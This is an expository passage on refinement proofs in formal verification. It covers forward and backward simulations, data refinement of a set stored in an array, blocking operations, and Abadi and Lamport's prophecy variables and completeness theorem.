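Lynch and Vaandrager show with two small machines that this can go wrong. Both have the states 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their only action is a. The first starts at 0 and each step adds 1, so it can continue forever. The second may start at any number, but each step subtracts 1, and it stops at 0. Every finite string of a's is a trace of both machines, since the second can start at the number equal to the string's length. The infinite string of a's is a trace of the first machine only.

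There is nevertheless a backward simulation from the first machine to the second, which links every state to every state. B1 clearly holds, and B2 holds because every state of the second machine is initial. B3 holds because the second machine can reach any state m by performing an a from m + 1, which the relation links to every state of the first machine. A backward simulation by itself therefore proves only that every finite trace of the implementation is a trace of the specification.

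To include infinite traces, Lynch and Vaandrager require the relation to be *image-finite*, meaning that it links each implementation state to only finitely many specification states. No backward simulation between the two counting machines satisfies this. By B1, the relation links state n of the first machine to some state m of the second. By n applications of B3, it also links state 0 to m + n. Since n can be as large as we like, the relation links state 0 to infinitely many states.

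The proof that image-finiteness is enough uses a version of König's lemma. A *root* of a graph is a node with no incoming edges. By the lemma, an infinite graph has an infinite path starting at a root if it has finitely many roots, each node has finitely many outgoing edges, and every node is reachable from some root. Since there are finitely many roots, infinitely many nodes are reachable from one of them. That root has finitely many successors, so infinitely many nodes are reachable from one of these. Repeating this step gives the infinite path.

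Given an infinite run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the implementation, we make a graph whose nodes are the pairs (u, i) in which the relation links sᵢ to u. An edge leads from (u, i) to (v, i + 1) if the specification can match the implementation's step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ by going from u to v. By B1, there is at least one node for each i, so the graph is infinite. By B3, every node with i > 0 has an incoming edge, so the roots are the nodes with i = 0 and every node can be reached from a root. Image-finiteness ensures that there are finitely many roots and finitely many edges out of each node. The lemma then gives an infinite path from a root. By B2, this path begins in an initial state of the specification, so it is the run we were looking for.

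For the two counting machines, the graph has infinitely many roots, and the path that starts at (m, 0) ends after m steps. There are arbitrarily long paths but no infinite one.

In practice, image-finiteness often follows from the specification. Lynch and Vaandrager say that a specification has *finite invisible nondeterminism* if it has finitely many initial states and each finite trace can lead from any given state to only finitely many others. Every backward simulation to such a specification is image-finite, as long as the implementation has no unreachable states. This is because some run of the implementation ends in each state s, and for every u related to s, the backward argument above finds a run of the specification that ends in u and has the same trace. Only finitely many states u can satisfy this. Early meets the condition, since it has at most five possible states after any trace.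 The machine that counts down does not, because it has infinitely many initial states.

Bengt Jonsson proposed a weaker requirement, that every infinite run of the implementation contain infinitely many states with finitely many links. Lynch and Vaandrager accept that this is enough but do not adopt it, because checking it means reasoning about whole runs, which simulations are meant to avoid.

*Coalgebraic Infinite Traces and Kleisli Simulations* (2015) includes both B1 and image-finiteness in its definition and extends the method from automata that read strings to automata that read trees.

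Forward simulations do not need image-finiteness because every state has only finitely many steps behind it, though it may have infinitely many ahead. This difference disappears in classical automata theory, where a trace is a finite string that ends in an accepting state. Hasuo's *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations* defines both kinds of simulation for such automata. In place of B1, it requires only that the relation link every accepting state of the implementation to an accepting state of the specification. Hasuo's forward simulations are relations from the specification to the implementation.

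### When a simulation must exist

A simulation proves trace inclusion, but trace inclusion does not guarantee that a given kind of simulation exists. Late and Early have the same traces, but there is no forward simulation from Late to Early. Lynch and Vaandrager give an example of trace inclusion without a backward simulation. The implementation has a single state, in which it repeats the action a for ever. The specification has two states, and its first a takes it from the initial state to the other, where it also repeats a for ever. B2 allows a backward simulation to link the implementation's state only to the specification's initial state. But the implementation can reach its state by performing a, and no step leads to the specification's initial state, so B3 fails. There is a forward simulation, which links the implementation's state to both states of the specification.

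However, Lynch and Vaandrager prove three results that each guarantee a particular kind of simulation under certain conditions. All three assume that every finite trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification.

If the specification is deterministic, there is a forward simulation. It links s to u whenever some finite trace can lead the implementation to s and the specification to u. F1 holds because the empty trace leads both machines to their initial states. For F2, suppose that a trace leads to s and u, and that the implementation then performs the action a and arrives at t. The longer trace is also a trace of the specification, so some run of the specification produces it. This run must pass through u just before a, since u is the only state that the shorter trace leads to. The specification can therefore perform a from u and reach a state linked to t.

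This last argument fails for Early. After the trace 0, Early may be in state 0(0), from which it cannot display 01. The averages example satisfies the condition because the inputs determine the list.

If exactly one run leads to each state of the implementation, there is a backward simulation. Each state s then has a single trace, and we link s to every state that the specification can be in at the moment it completes this trace. Late meets the condition because its state is the string it has displayed, and the construction gives exactly the relation in the table above. We need "at the moment" to satisfy B2. Early can move from start to (01) without displaying anything, but it has already completed the empty trace at start, so the relation does not link Late's start to (01).

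To check B3 for a visible step from s to t, take any state v that the relation links to t. The specification arrived in v by performing the last action of t's trace. Earlier in the same run, it completed the trace of s, and the state it reached then is linked to s. If the step is internal, s and t have the same trace and the same links, so the specification can stay in v. B1 holds because every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification. If the specification also has finite invisible nondeterminism, the relation is image-finite.

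The argument works only if a single trace leads to s. In the machine that repeats a in a single state, every finite string of a's leads to that state. The specification's initial state fits the empty string, but performing an a cannot lead to it.

A refinement mapping exists if the specification is deterministic and exactly one run leads to each state of the implementation. Each state of the implementation then determines a trace, and each trace determines a state of the specification. Both conditions hold when Early is the implementation and Late is the specification, and the resulting mapping erases the brackets.

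Lynch and Vaandrager show that if the specification is deterministic and the implementation has no unreachable states, every backward simulation is a refinement mapping, so looking for a backward simulation gains nothing. None of the three results covers an implementation that discards part of its history when its specification also makes a choice too early. For finite traces, however, a forward simulation to some intermediate machine, followed by a backward simulation from there to the specification, always works.

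## A set stored in an array

Hoare's 1972 example is a small set of integers kept in an array. Programs that use the set insert numbers, remove them and test whether a number is a member, but they never access the array directly. *SmallIntSet kommentiert*, a Java class from the Free University of Berlin, stores such a set in an array of 100 positions, with a counter m. The first m positions hold the members, and the contents of the other positions do not matter. If m = 2 and the array begins 7, 4, 9, the set is {4, 7}.

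The set is the specification, and the array with its counter is the implementation. An *abstraction function* maps each array to the set it represents, here the integers in the first m positions. Different arrays can represent the same set. For example, 7, 4 and 4, 7 both represent {4, 7}. Hoare's method also needs an invariant. Here it is enough that m lies between 0 and 100 and that the first m positions hold different integers. *Array-based Containers*, notes for the University of Michigan programming course EECS 280, lists the same two conditions for a similar class.

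Let us check the insertion of an integer i. In the specification, this adds i to the set. If the set already has 100 other members, it stays the same and the program gets an error. The Java class first searches the first m positions for i, which leads to three cases:

- If i is there, the array stays the same. The set already contains i, so adding i does not change the set either.
- If i is not there and m = 100, the program gets an error. By the invariant, the array holds 100 different integers, so the set is full too.
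- If i is not there and m is less than 100, the class writes i into the next position and adds 1 to m. The array now represents the old set with i added. The invariant still holds, because i differs from the other members and m is at most 100.

The second case would fail without the invariant, because a full array with duplicates represents a set that still has room. Removal needs the invariant too, since the class deletes only the first copy it finds. Removing 7 from the array 7, 4, 7 would leave 4, 7, which still contains 7.

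For every operation, we must get the same set whether we run the operation on the array and then apply the abstraction function, or apply the function first and then run the operation on the set. The abstraction function is thus a refinement mapping, and the invariant plays the same role as in the averages example.

### Does every set need an array?

The Vienna Development Method (VDM), which derives programs from mathematical specifications, adopted Hoare's approach and added two requirements. The concrete type had to be *adequate*, meaning that it can represent every value of the abstract type. The array is adequate because any set of up to 100 integers fits into it. The abstract type had to be *fully abstract*, meaning that for any two different values, some sequence of operations distinguishes them. *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, dropped both requirements.

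An implementation can be correct without being adequate. Suppose a specification starts with the empty set and has a single operation, which inserts either 4 or 7. An implementation that always inserts 4 is correct and never needs to represent {7} or {4, 7}, but adequacy would require a representation for both.

Full abstraction excludes some convenient specifications. For example, the averages machine that keeps a list of its inputs is not fully abstract, because its later outputs are the same whether the list is ⟨3, −2⟩ or ⟨0, 1⟩. He and colleagues also replaced the abstraction function with a relation, so that one array could correspond to several abstract values. Their rule still covers the older method, since every refinement step in VDM is a case of downward simulation, according to de Roever in *Data Refinement*.

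### Every program that uses the type

In the model of He and colleagues, a *data type* has a set of internal states and three kinds of relation:

- The *initialisation* links the variables of the program that uses the type to the type's internal states.
- Each *operation* links internal states to internal states.
- The *finalisation* links internal states back to the program's variables.

Only the result of the finalisation is visible to the program. All these relations are *total*, meaning that each links every starting state to at least one end state. Without this requirement, an operation that was the empty relation would satisfy every inclusion below.

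We write R ; S for the relation that first follows R and then S. Let A be the abstract type and C the concrete one, with initialisations AI and CI, finalisations AF and CF, and operations A₁, A₂, … and C₁, C₂, …. The type C *refines* A if the following holds for every program P:

> CI ; P(C) ; CF ⊆ AI ; P(A) ; AF

Here P(C) is the program using C's operations, and P(A) is the same program using A's. The inclusion means that any result a program can get with C is also possible with A. The programs may contain choices, conditions and recursion, so there are infinitely many. De Roever presents simulation as the way to replace these infinitely many inclusions with one for each operation, plus one each for initialisation and finalisation.

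A *downward simulation* R runs from the states of the specification to those of the implementation, while an *upward simulation* S runs from the implementation to the specification. They satisfy these conditions:

| | Downward | Upward |
|---|---|---|
| initialisation | CI ⊆ AI ; R | CI ; S ⊆ AI |
| each operation | R ; Cᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ ; R | Cᵢ ; S ⊆ S ; Aᵢ |
| finalisation | R ; CF ⊆ AF | CF ⊆ S ; AF |

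The conditions for initialisation and operations are those of forward and backward simulations, written as inclusions. The finalisation conditions are new, and the method needs them because the results are the only thing that the program sees:

- Downward: if R links a to c, then any result that C can give from c is one that A can give from a.
- Upward: any result that C can give from c is one that A can give from at least one state linked to c.

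The upward condition also ensures that every state of C has at least one link, since CF always gives a result.

The proof that a downward simulation is enough takes one line for each condition. For a program that calls two operations, it runs as follows:

- CI ; C₁ ; C₂ ; CF
- ⊆ AI ; R ; C₁ ; C₂ ; CF
- ⊆ AI ; A₁ ; R ; C₂ ; CF
- ⊆ AI ; A₁ ; A₂ ; R ; CF
- ⊆ AI ; A₁ ; A₂ ; AF

The downward proof introduces R at the left, moves it past one operation at a time and eliminates it at the right. The upward proof introduces S at the right and moves it left. For programs with loops or recursion, He and colleagues also require S to be *finitary*, which serves the same purpose as image-finiteness did for the machine that counts down.

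The downward conditions can also help in writing the implementation because, given R and an abstract operation, they determine the most permissive correct concrete operation. Hoare, He and Sanders develop such calculations for both kinds of simulation in *Prespecification in data refinement* (1987). Suppose the array holds 7, 4 and a program inserts 9. The calculation allows any array that represents {4, 7, 9}, so the three numbers may appear in any of six orders. The Java class produces 7, 4, 9, which is one of them.

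### Reserve and release

Now suppose that the set is {4, 7} and that the type has two further operations. In the specification, *reserve* secretly picks a member and *release* returns it. The implementation only notes that a reservation exists and picks the member at release. To keep the example small, we allow only one reservation:

| | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| reserve | start → has 4 or has 7 | start → busy |
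| release | has 4 → gave 4, has 7 → gave 7 | busy → gave 4 or gave 7 |

In any other state, the two operations change nothing, so they are total. The finalisation gives the program the number the type returned, or "none" if it has not returned one. A program that calls reserve and then release gets 4 or 7 from either type, and the implementation refines the specification.

However, there is no downward simulation. Such a relation R would have to link the specification's start to the implementation's start. After *reserve*, the implementation is *busy*, so R would have to link *has 4* or *has 7* to *busy*. If R links *has 4* to *busy*, it must also link *gave 4* to *gave 7*, because the implementation's *release* can lead from *busy* to *gave 7*, while the specification's *release* leads from *has 4* only to *gave 4*. This violates the finalisation condition, because the implementation can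 give the program 7 where the specification can only give 4. Linking *has 7* to *busy* fails in the same way.

A single secret pick did not cause this problem when the two machines displayed one bit, because Early could delay its pick until Late displayed its bit. Here the program calls reserve, and the specification has to match that call with its own reserve instead of waiting until release.

An upward simulation does exist, linking busy to both has 4 and has 7, and every other state to the state with the same name. But none exists if the specification also counts, internally, how many calls came out of turn. The count starts at 0, so S can link the implementation's start only to start with count 0. If a program calls release too early, the implementation stays in start. The operation condition then requires that release can take the specification to start with count 0 from some linked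 state. No such state exists, because an early release always raises the count. With the counter, neither kind of simulation works alone, although the implementation is still correct.

### Sets of candidates

He Jifeng and colleagues show that the two kinds of simulation together are enough to prove any refinement. If C refines A, there is an intermediate type B with an upward simulation from B to A and a downward simulation from B to C.

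B's states are sets of states of A, and B is deterministic until its finalisation. Each set contains the *candidates*, which are the states A could be in after the calls so far. Each operation of B takes a set to the set of all states that A's corresponding operation can reach from at least one candidate. The finalisation may give any result that A could give from one of the candidates. Automata theory uses the same construction to turn a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one.

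Without the counter, the three types go through these states:

| | A (specification) | B (candidates) | C (implementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the beginning | start | {start} | start |
| after reserve | has 4 or has 7 | {has 4, has 7} | busy |
| after release | gave 4 or gave 7 | {gave 4, gave 7} | gave 4 or gave 7 |

The upward simulation from B to A links each set to its members. B's only candidate at the beginning is start, which is an initial state of A. The condition on operations holds because each candidate in the new set is reached from some candidate in the old one. For example, if release takes B from {has 4, has 7} to {gave 4, gave 7}, then A can go from has 7 to gave 7. The finalisation condition holds because B gives only results that one of its candidates could give.

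The downward simulation from B to C links {start} to start, {has 4, has 7} to busy, and {gave 4, gave 7} to both gave 4 and gave 7. If C goes from busy to gave 7, B goes to {gave 4, gave 7}, which the relation links to gave 7. If C then gives the program 7, B can do the same, because its state contains gave 7. B does not choose between 4 and 7 until the finalisation, so the argument against a downward simulation from A does not apply.

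The general proof links a set to a state of C whenever the same sequence of calls, with the same initial values of the program's variables, can lead to both. Since B is deterministic, each sequence leads to exactly one set, and the conditions for initialisation and operations follow. For the finalisation, suppose C can give a certain result after a sequence of calls. Because C refines A, A can give the same result from some state it can reach by those calls. That state is one of the candidates, so B can give the result too. This is the only step in either proof that uses the assumption that C refines A.

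The same construction works for the counter. After reserve, both candidates have the same count, and the downward simulation relates the set to busy whatever the count is. The upward simulation need not account for the count missing from the implementation, because B keeps it.

### Traces in the middle

Lynch and Vaandrager prove a version of this theorem for state machines with visible actions. If every finite trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification, there is an intermediate machine with a forward simulation from the implementation to it and a backward simulation from it to the specification. They build the intermediate machine from the implementation, while He and colleagues build theirs from the specification.

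The states of this machine are the finite traces of the implementation. The machine starts with the empty trace, and each step adds one action to the end. Suppose the visible actions are reserve, "return 4" and "return 7", where reserve must come first and only one return can follow it. The machine then has four states: the empty trace, reserve, reserve followed by return 4, and reserve followed by return 7.

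The proof needs only two of the results about when a simulation must exist. The intermediate machine's state is its trace, so the machine is deterministic and there is a forward simulation from the implementation to it. Exactly one run leads to each of its states, so there is a backward simulation from it to the specification. If the specification has finite invisible nondeterminism, the proof also covers infinite traces. In the example with two displayed bits, Late already has the form of the intermediate machine, so a backward simulation alone was enough.

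Lynch and Vaandrager also describe a way to do without the intermediate machine. A *forward-backward simulation* links each state of the implementation to one or more non-empty sets of specification states, under two conditions:

- The relation links every initial state of the implementation to at least one set whose members are all initial.
- If the implementation can step from s to t, and the relation links s to a set X, then it links t to some set Y such that the specification can match the step by reaching each member of Y from some member of X.

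We choose Y by working forwards from the start of the step, then check each of its members by working backwards. For reserve and release, the relation links busy to {has 4, has 7}. When the implementation returns 4, we can choose Y = {gave 4}, since the specification reaches gave 4 from has 4. No member of Y has to be reachable from has 7, so the relation can drop that candidate.

Klarlund and Schneider introduced forward-backward simulations for machines without internal actions. Lynch and Vaandrager show that a forward-backward simulation exists exactly when there is a forward simulation to some intermediate machine and a backward simulation from there to the specification. They also define backward-forward simulations, which reverse the order and are also complete for finite traces. For infinite traces the order matters, because an image-finite backward-forward simulation may not exist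 even when the specification has finite invisible nondeterminism.

### When an operation can be blocked

All the operations so far are total, since inserting into a full set gives an error and releasing too early changes nothing. Many specifications leave such cases undefined, which makes their operations *partial* relations. Boiten and Derrick (2010), in *Incompleteness of Relational Simulations in the Blocking Paradigm*, distinguish several ways to interpret the undefined cases. Under the *non-blocking* reading, an operation's definition is a contract, and anything may happen if a program calls the operation in a state that the contract does not cover. Under the *blocking* reading, the definition is a guard, and a program that calls the operation when the guard is false gets stuck.

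Both readings make partial relations total by adding an error state, ⊥. From a state where an operation is undefined, it leads to every state, including ⊥, under the non-blocking reading, and only to ⊥ under the blocking reading. The theory of total relations then applies, and eliminating ⊥ from its conditions gives simulation rules for partial types. The blocking rules include an additional condition, *applicability*. For a downward simulation, it requires that if the specification can perform an operation in a state, the implementation can perform it in every linked state.

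Bolton, Davies and Woodcock claimed in 1999 that the blocking rules were jointly complete. Boiten and Derrick show that they are not, using two types with a single operation b. At the first b, the specification secretly chooses whether it will perform b once or three times in all. The implementation chooses between once, twice and three times. A program learns only whether it completed or got stuck:

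| Program | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| b | completes | completes |
| b, b | completes or gets stuck | completes or gets stuck |
| b, b, b | completes or gets stuck | completes or gets stuck |
| four or more | gets stuck | gets stuck |

The results are the same, so the implementation refines the specification. But the implementation can perform b twice and then refuse a third, which the specification never does because it performs a second b only if it has chosen to perform three.

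The completeness proof breaks down at the candidate construction. After two calls of b, the specification has either performed both or got stuck at the second, so the set of candidates contains one ordinary state and ⊥. Finalising this set may give success or failure. In a blocking type, finalisation gives success for every ordinary state and failure for ⊥, so no single state allows both outcomes. The intermediate type is a valid total type, but it therefore does not come from any partial type under the blocking reading. The 1999 proof omitted this check. The problem does not arise under the non-blocking reading, because a set that contains ⊥ also contains every other state, and the two simulations remain jointly complete.

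This refutes the proof but not the theorem, since some other chain of intermediate types might still work. To rule this out, Boiten and Derrick use *failures refinement*, a stricter notion from the theory of communicating processes that compares what a process can refuse after each trace. For types with only one operation, the blocking simulation rules are the same as the rules for failures refinement, which are known to be sound. Any chain of blocking simulations between the two types would therefore prove failures refinement. But failures refinement does not hold here, because the implementation can refuse a third b after two and the specification cannot, so no such chain exists.

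Lynch and Vaandrager's theorem also allows partial operations, but it is not affected because it compares only traces. Every trace of the implementation that stops after two b's is also a trace of the specification. However, comparing only traces does not reveal that the implementation may get stuck where the specification would not.

Allowing more data types restores completeness. Reeves and Streader, in *Guarded Operations, Refinement and Simulation*, consider types with operations that may succeed or get stuck when started from the same state. The set of candidates is then a valid state, and the original proof works. They regard the choice between the two definitions as largely a matter of taste.

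Gardiner and Morgan's single complete rule avoids the problem differently. Reeves and Streader explain that it uses sets of candidates only as a step in the calculation, so the sets do not have to form a data type. They suggest that proof tools could generate the necessary checks automatically, but warn that such checks may be harder to prove than a simulation that a person has designed. Boiten and Derrick suggest replacing blocking refinement with failures refinement, for which downward and upward simulations are jointly complete once the upward rules include a stronger applicability condition.

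## A counter that must stop

When a specification makes a choice before the implementation does, Abadi and Lamport keep the refinement mapping and add a variable to the implementation, as they do when the implementation doesn't record enough of its past. Following a suggestion by Jim Saxe, they introduced the *prophecy variable*, which holds a guess about the rest of the run and leaves the traces unchanged.

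They illustrate it with a counter that starts at 0, counts up by ones and stops at some number below ten. An observer sees the number. An internal flag starts as *counting* and becomes *done* when the counter stops. There are two kinds of step:

- count: if the flag is counting and the number is below 9, add 1 to the number
- finish: if the flag is counting, change it to done

The counter has no liveness condition, so it may also stutter for ever before the flag changes. Now we add a variable, left, that predicts how many more times the counter will count. It is a natural number, and the number plus left never exceeds 9. The rules become:

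- start: the number is 0, the flag is counting, and left is anything from 0 to 9
- count: if the flag is counting and left is above 0, add 1 to the number and subtract 1 from left
- finish: if the flag is counting and left is 0, change the flag to done

A run that stops at 3 goes through these states:

| | number | flag | left |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | counting | 3 |
| count | 1 | counting | 2 |
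| count | 2 | counting | 1 |
| count | 3 | counting | 0 |
| finish | 3 | done | 0 |

The old counter chooses at every number whether to continue or finish. The new one chooses at the start, when `left` gets its value. It may still stutter forever at 1 with `left` at 2, so `left` predicts only the maximum number of steps remaining.

The proof needs the prediction if the flag that marks the end of counting is visible and the specification picks its stopping number in advance. A refinement mapping from the old counter would have to assign one stopping number to the initial state. If it assigned 0, it would fail when the counter went past 0, and if it assigned any other number, it would fail when the flag was set at 0. A mapping from the new counter can set the stopping number to the current number plus *left*. If the flag is hidden, the proof needs no prediction, because the mapping can always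 choose 9 and the specification may stutter forever at any number before that.

### Six conditions

Abadi and Lamport give conditions under which an added variable p is a prophecy variable. In their simplest form, these are:

- **P1.** Each state of the new machine consists of a state of the old machine and a value of p.
- **P2.** A state of the new machine is initial exactly when removing p from it gives an initial state of the old machine.
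- **P3.** Removing p from any step of the new machine gives a step of the old machine or a stuttering step.
- **P4.** If the old machine can step from s to s′, then for any value of p that the new machine allows with s′, the new machine can arrive there in one step from s with some value of p.
- **P5.** A run of the new machine satisfies the liveness condition exactly when the same run without p satisfies the old one.
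- **P6.** Every state of the old machine goes with at least one value of p, and with only finitely many.

P1, P3 and P5 are the same as H1, H3 and H5 for history variables, and P4 is H4 with time reversed. The new counter violates H4 because the old counter can go from 6 to 7, but the new one cannot when `left` is 0. It satisfies P4 because, whatever value `left` has at 7, the new counter can reach that state from 6 with `left` one higher.

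P2 is stricter than H2. We choose the values of a history variable forward from the start of the run, so one suitable value for each initial state is enough. We choose the values of a prophecy variable backward from the end, and the later choices may require any of the values that go with an initial state, so all of them must be allowed at the start.

P6 has no counterpart among the history conditions. A history variable may take infinitely many values in the same state of the old machine, as the list did in the averages example. Abadi and Lamport's counter violates P6 only because its set of states includes numbers above 9, for which left has no possible value. These states never occur, so we can leave them out.

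The proof that the traces stay the same follows the one for backward simulations. For a finite run of the old machine, P6 gives a value of p for the last state, P4 gives the earlier values one by one, and P2 ensures that the first value is allowed. For an infinite run, we again use König's lemma, which requires the finiteness in P6.

### Removing the bound

If we remove the limit of 9 from both versions, the counter may stop at any number, or never. P1 to P5 still hold because the steps work as before, but P6 fails because each state in which the counter is still counting now corresponds to infinitely many values of left.

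The old counter can produce 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, but the new one cannot, because left starts at some natural number and decreases by 1 each time. Adding left introduces a liveness condition that the counter must stop, although no single step of the new machine looks wrong. Someone could then use left to prove that the old counter always stops, which is false.

*Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* gives a more drastic example, which Wim Hesselink calls the unsound doomsday prophet. The machine counts from 0 to 12 repeatedly, and its liveness condition requires it to keep moving for ever. The added variable k starts at any natural number and decreases by 1 at each step, and the machine cannot move when k is 0. The enlarged machine has no runs, because k would eventually reach 0 and stop the machine, violating the liveness condition.

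Requiring k to be below 1000 would restore finiteness but violate P4, because a step can end with k at 999, and that step would have to start with k at 1000. The counter that stops below ten avoids this because left can be 9 only when the number is 0, and no counting step leads to 0.

### A clock that ticks every ten seconds

A refinement mapping may also fail to exist because the specification takes more steps than the implementation, as the taped clock did compared with the hour clock. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two clocks that show hours and minutes and keep the seconds internal. One advances one second per step and the other advances ten, and they have the same traces.

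To prove that the one-second clock implements the ten-second clock, we round the time down to a multiple of ten seconds. To prove the converse, we have to slow the ten-second clock down because, as Abadi and Lamport point out, its display may change every six steps, whereas the one-second clock takes 59 internal steps between changes.

Abadi and Lamport let prophecy variables do this by relaxing two conditions:

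- **P2, relaxed.** Removing p from an initial state of the new machine gives an initial state of the old one. The new machine can reach every state that goes with an old initial state by starting in one of its own initial states and changing only p.
- **P4, relaxed.** After the step from s to s′, the new machine may take further steps that change only p before it arrives at the required value.

For the ten-second clock, we can use a variable p that runs from 0 to 9. While the clock stands still, p goes up by 1 at a time. The clock may advance only when p is 9, and p then returns to 0. The mapping adds p to the seconds, so 07:30:20 with p at 4 becomes 07:30:24. The seconds of the ten-second clock are at most 50, so adding p never changes the minute. P6 holds because p has ten values.

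A history variable could not slow the clock in this way, because H4 requires that the machine can take its next real step immediately, whatever the variable's value. The variable p satisfies the conditions for a prophecy variable but does not predict anything. Lamport and Merz later treated variables that only add stuttering as a separate kind.

### The completeness theorem

Abadi and Lamport prove that history and prophecy variables are enough for a large class of machines. In their theorem, the liveness condition may be any condition on whole runs that ignores stuttering, whether or not it expresses liveness, so we will call it the *side condition*. Suppose that every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification, and that three hypotheses hold:

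- The implementation is *machine closed*.
- The specification has *finite invisible nondeterminism*.
- The specification is *internally continuous*.

Then one can add a history variable to the implementation, and a prophecy variable to the result, so that the enlarged machine has a refinement mapping to the specification. Abadi and Lamport show with an example why they need each hypothesis.

A machine is machine closed if every finite run that its steps allow can be extended to a run that also satisfies the side condition. To see why this matters, take any specification that has no side condition and whose traces form a safety property, and an implementation that has no internal state and may step from any visible state to any other. Only the implementation's side condition restricts its behavior, by requiring the trace to be one that the specification allows.

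The implementation is correct by definition, but a refinement mapping has to match every step. If the specification is the hour clock, the implementation's steps include a jump from 7 to 3, which the hour clock cannot match. No run that satisfies the side condition contains this jump, but R3 does not depend on the side condition. An invariant does not help, because 7 and 3 are both valid states. Adding a variable does not help either, because it changes only the state machine and must not exclude any of its steps.

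People usually try to write side conditions that exclude no finite run, such as "the counter eventually stops". Abadi and Lamport show that a machine-closed description exists for every property.

### Hidden choices and liveness

Finite invisible nondeterminism means that each finite beginning of a trace could come from only finitely many internal histories, not counting stuttering. The unbounded counter shows what goes wrong without this property. Let the specification be the version with `left`, and the implementation the version without `left`, plus the side condition that it must stop. Both can stop at any number, and neither can count forever.

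The implementation is machine closed, because it can stop after any finite run. The specification is internally continuous, as any specification without a side condition is. To construct a refinement mapping, we need a variable that predicts `left`. But `left` can start at any natural number, so the variable would violate P6.

In this case, adding the variable would have been harmless, because the side condition already forbids the run that never stops. Replacing P6 with the weaker requirement that the new machine has the same traces as the old one would not help, though. The new machine here is the specification, so checking that requirement means proving that the implementation is correct, which was the original goal.

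Abadi and Lamport also have a more general reason for this hypothesis. They want a state machine without a side condition to express only safety, and an infinite hidden choice can bring in liveness. For example, a machine may show 0, then show 1 while making a hidden choice of any natural number n, then count up n more times and stop. The count must stop, which is a liveness property, even though the machine has no side condition. Abadi and Lamport prove that this cannot happen if the machine has finite invisible nondeterminism.

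Conversely, every safety property of traces has a machine of this kind, whose internal state is the visible history so far. They also mention a weaker hypothesis, which allows an infinite hidden choice as long as the trace eventually reveals all but finitely much of it. They did not adopt it because it would require more powerful prophecy variables and more complicated proofs.

### A flag that tells whether the run will end

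The example for internal continuity is a specification that counts up by ones from 0 and has a hidden flag. The machine sets the flag to true or false at the start and never changes it. The side condition requires the flag to be true if the counter stops and false if it counts for ever. The implementation is a counter without a flag or side condition, which may stop anywhere or not at all. It has the same traces as the specification.

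A prophecy variable with two values, which predicts only whether the counter will stop, is not enough. It satisfies P1 to P6, but adding it does not rule out any runs, so the enlarged machine has a run in which the variable predicts a stop and the counter counts for ever. The mapping would send this run to one with the flag set to true, which the specification forbids, so R4 fails.

For the counter that stops below ten, a wrong prediction can be detected because the counter cannot keep counting when `left` is 0. But a prediction that the counter will stop at some unspecified time cannot be shown wrong at any particular moment.

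A more elaborate variable does not help. For each number n, the enlarged machine has a run that stops at n, and the mapping must set the flag to true throughout this run. By P6, each state of the counter can occur with only finitely many values of the variable. By König's argument, there is then a run that counts forever and whose every finite initial part also begins runs that stop. The mapping therefore sets the flag to true throughout the endless run too. Abadi and Lamport show that adding a history variable first makes no difference.

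A specification is internally continuous if every run it forbids has either a forbidden trace or a finite prefix that no permitted run begins with. The specification with the flag is not internally continuous. It forbids the endless run with the flag set to true, but that run has a permitted trace, and each of its finite prefixes is the beginning of a permitted run.

One can make any specification internally continuous, without changing its traces, by permitting every run of its state machine that has a permitted trace. In the example, this would permit both values of the flag in every run, so the flag would no longer mean anything.

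Specifications that express only safety are internally continuous, so it is enough to write the two machines in a suitable form. If the specification also has a side condition and is not internally continuous, one can still prove its safety part separately, as long as the implementation is machine closed and the specification's state machine has finite invisible nondeterminism. For the counter with the flag, the safety part says that the number starts at 0 and goes up by ones. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether anything similar could be proved for arbitrary liveness properties.

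### How the proof works

The proof adds a history variable h that records the whole run so far. The prophecy variable p is an initial stretch of a run of the specification, with no stuttering and the same visible parts as h. The refinement mapping returns the last state in p.

Late and Early, the two machines that display two bits, provide an example if we treat the displayed string as the visible part of the state. When Late has displayed 0, h is the list start, 0. For p there are two possibilities:

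- start, (00), 0(0)
- start, (01), 0(1)

Both record the past, but the specification's past may already contain choices that the implementation has not made. If p ends in 0(0), the enlarged machine can only display another 0, because p must remain the beginning of a run of Early. So p predicts the second bit.

Each step of the enlarged machine adds one state to p, takes a step of the implementation, or does both. For example, when Early picks 00, p gets the state (00) while Late stutters. So the proof needs the relaxed forms of P2 and P4, which allow extra stuttering.

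Each hypothesis has a particular place in the proof:

- **Machine closure** ensures that h is a history variable. The values of h are the beginnings of runs that satisfy the side condition. If the state machine could take a step that leads outside these, there would be no value of h for the next state, and H4 would fail.
- **Finite invisible nondeterminism** ensures that there are only finitely many values of p for each h, as P6 requires. There is at least one because the implementation is correct, so the specification has a run with the same trace.
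- **Internal continuity** ensures R4. Every finite part of the run that the mapping produces is the beginning of a permitted run of the specification, and its trace is permitted because the implementation is correct. Internal continuity then implies that the run itself is permitted.

R1 to R3 follow from the definition of p. The last state of p has the same visible part as the implementation's current state, the first state of p is initial, and any two consecutive states in p form a step of the specification.

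The hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, the identity function is a refinement mapping from any specification to itself, even one that does not satisfy the hypotheses.

Abadi and Lamport also consider removing the hypotheses about the specification. If we replace P6 with the requirement that the new machine has the same traces as the old one, the theorem no longer needs finite invisible nondeterminism or internal continuity. The variable can then contain a complete infinite run of the specification and a position in it, and the mapping returns the state at that position. But showing that the traces are the same is as hard as the original problem, and Abadi and Lamport consider this version of so little practical value that they do not state it formally.

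The theorem is about sets of states and runs, not specification languages. A language might be able to describe both machines but not the variables or the mapping between the machines. Abadi and Lamport leave open which languages are sufficient. Lynch and Vaandrager give the same warning about their intermediate machines, and add that the language used for the relations must also be able to express the simulations.

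### Variables and simulations are equivalent

He and colleagues had already proved that two kinds of simulation are enough for data types. Hesselink notes that their paper and Abadi and Lamport's do not refer to each other, and that the two do not have a single reference in common. Lynch and Vaandrager connect the two approaches by translating added variables into relations. They define two kinds:

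- A *history relation* is a forward simulation whose inverse is a refinement mapping.
- A *prophecy relation* is a backward simulation whose inverse is a refinement mapping.

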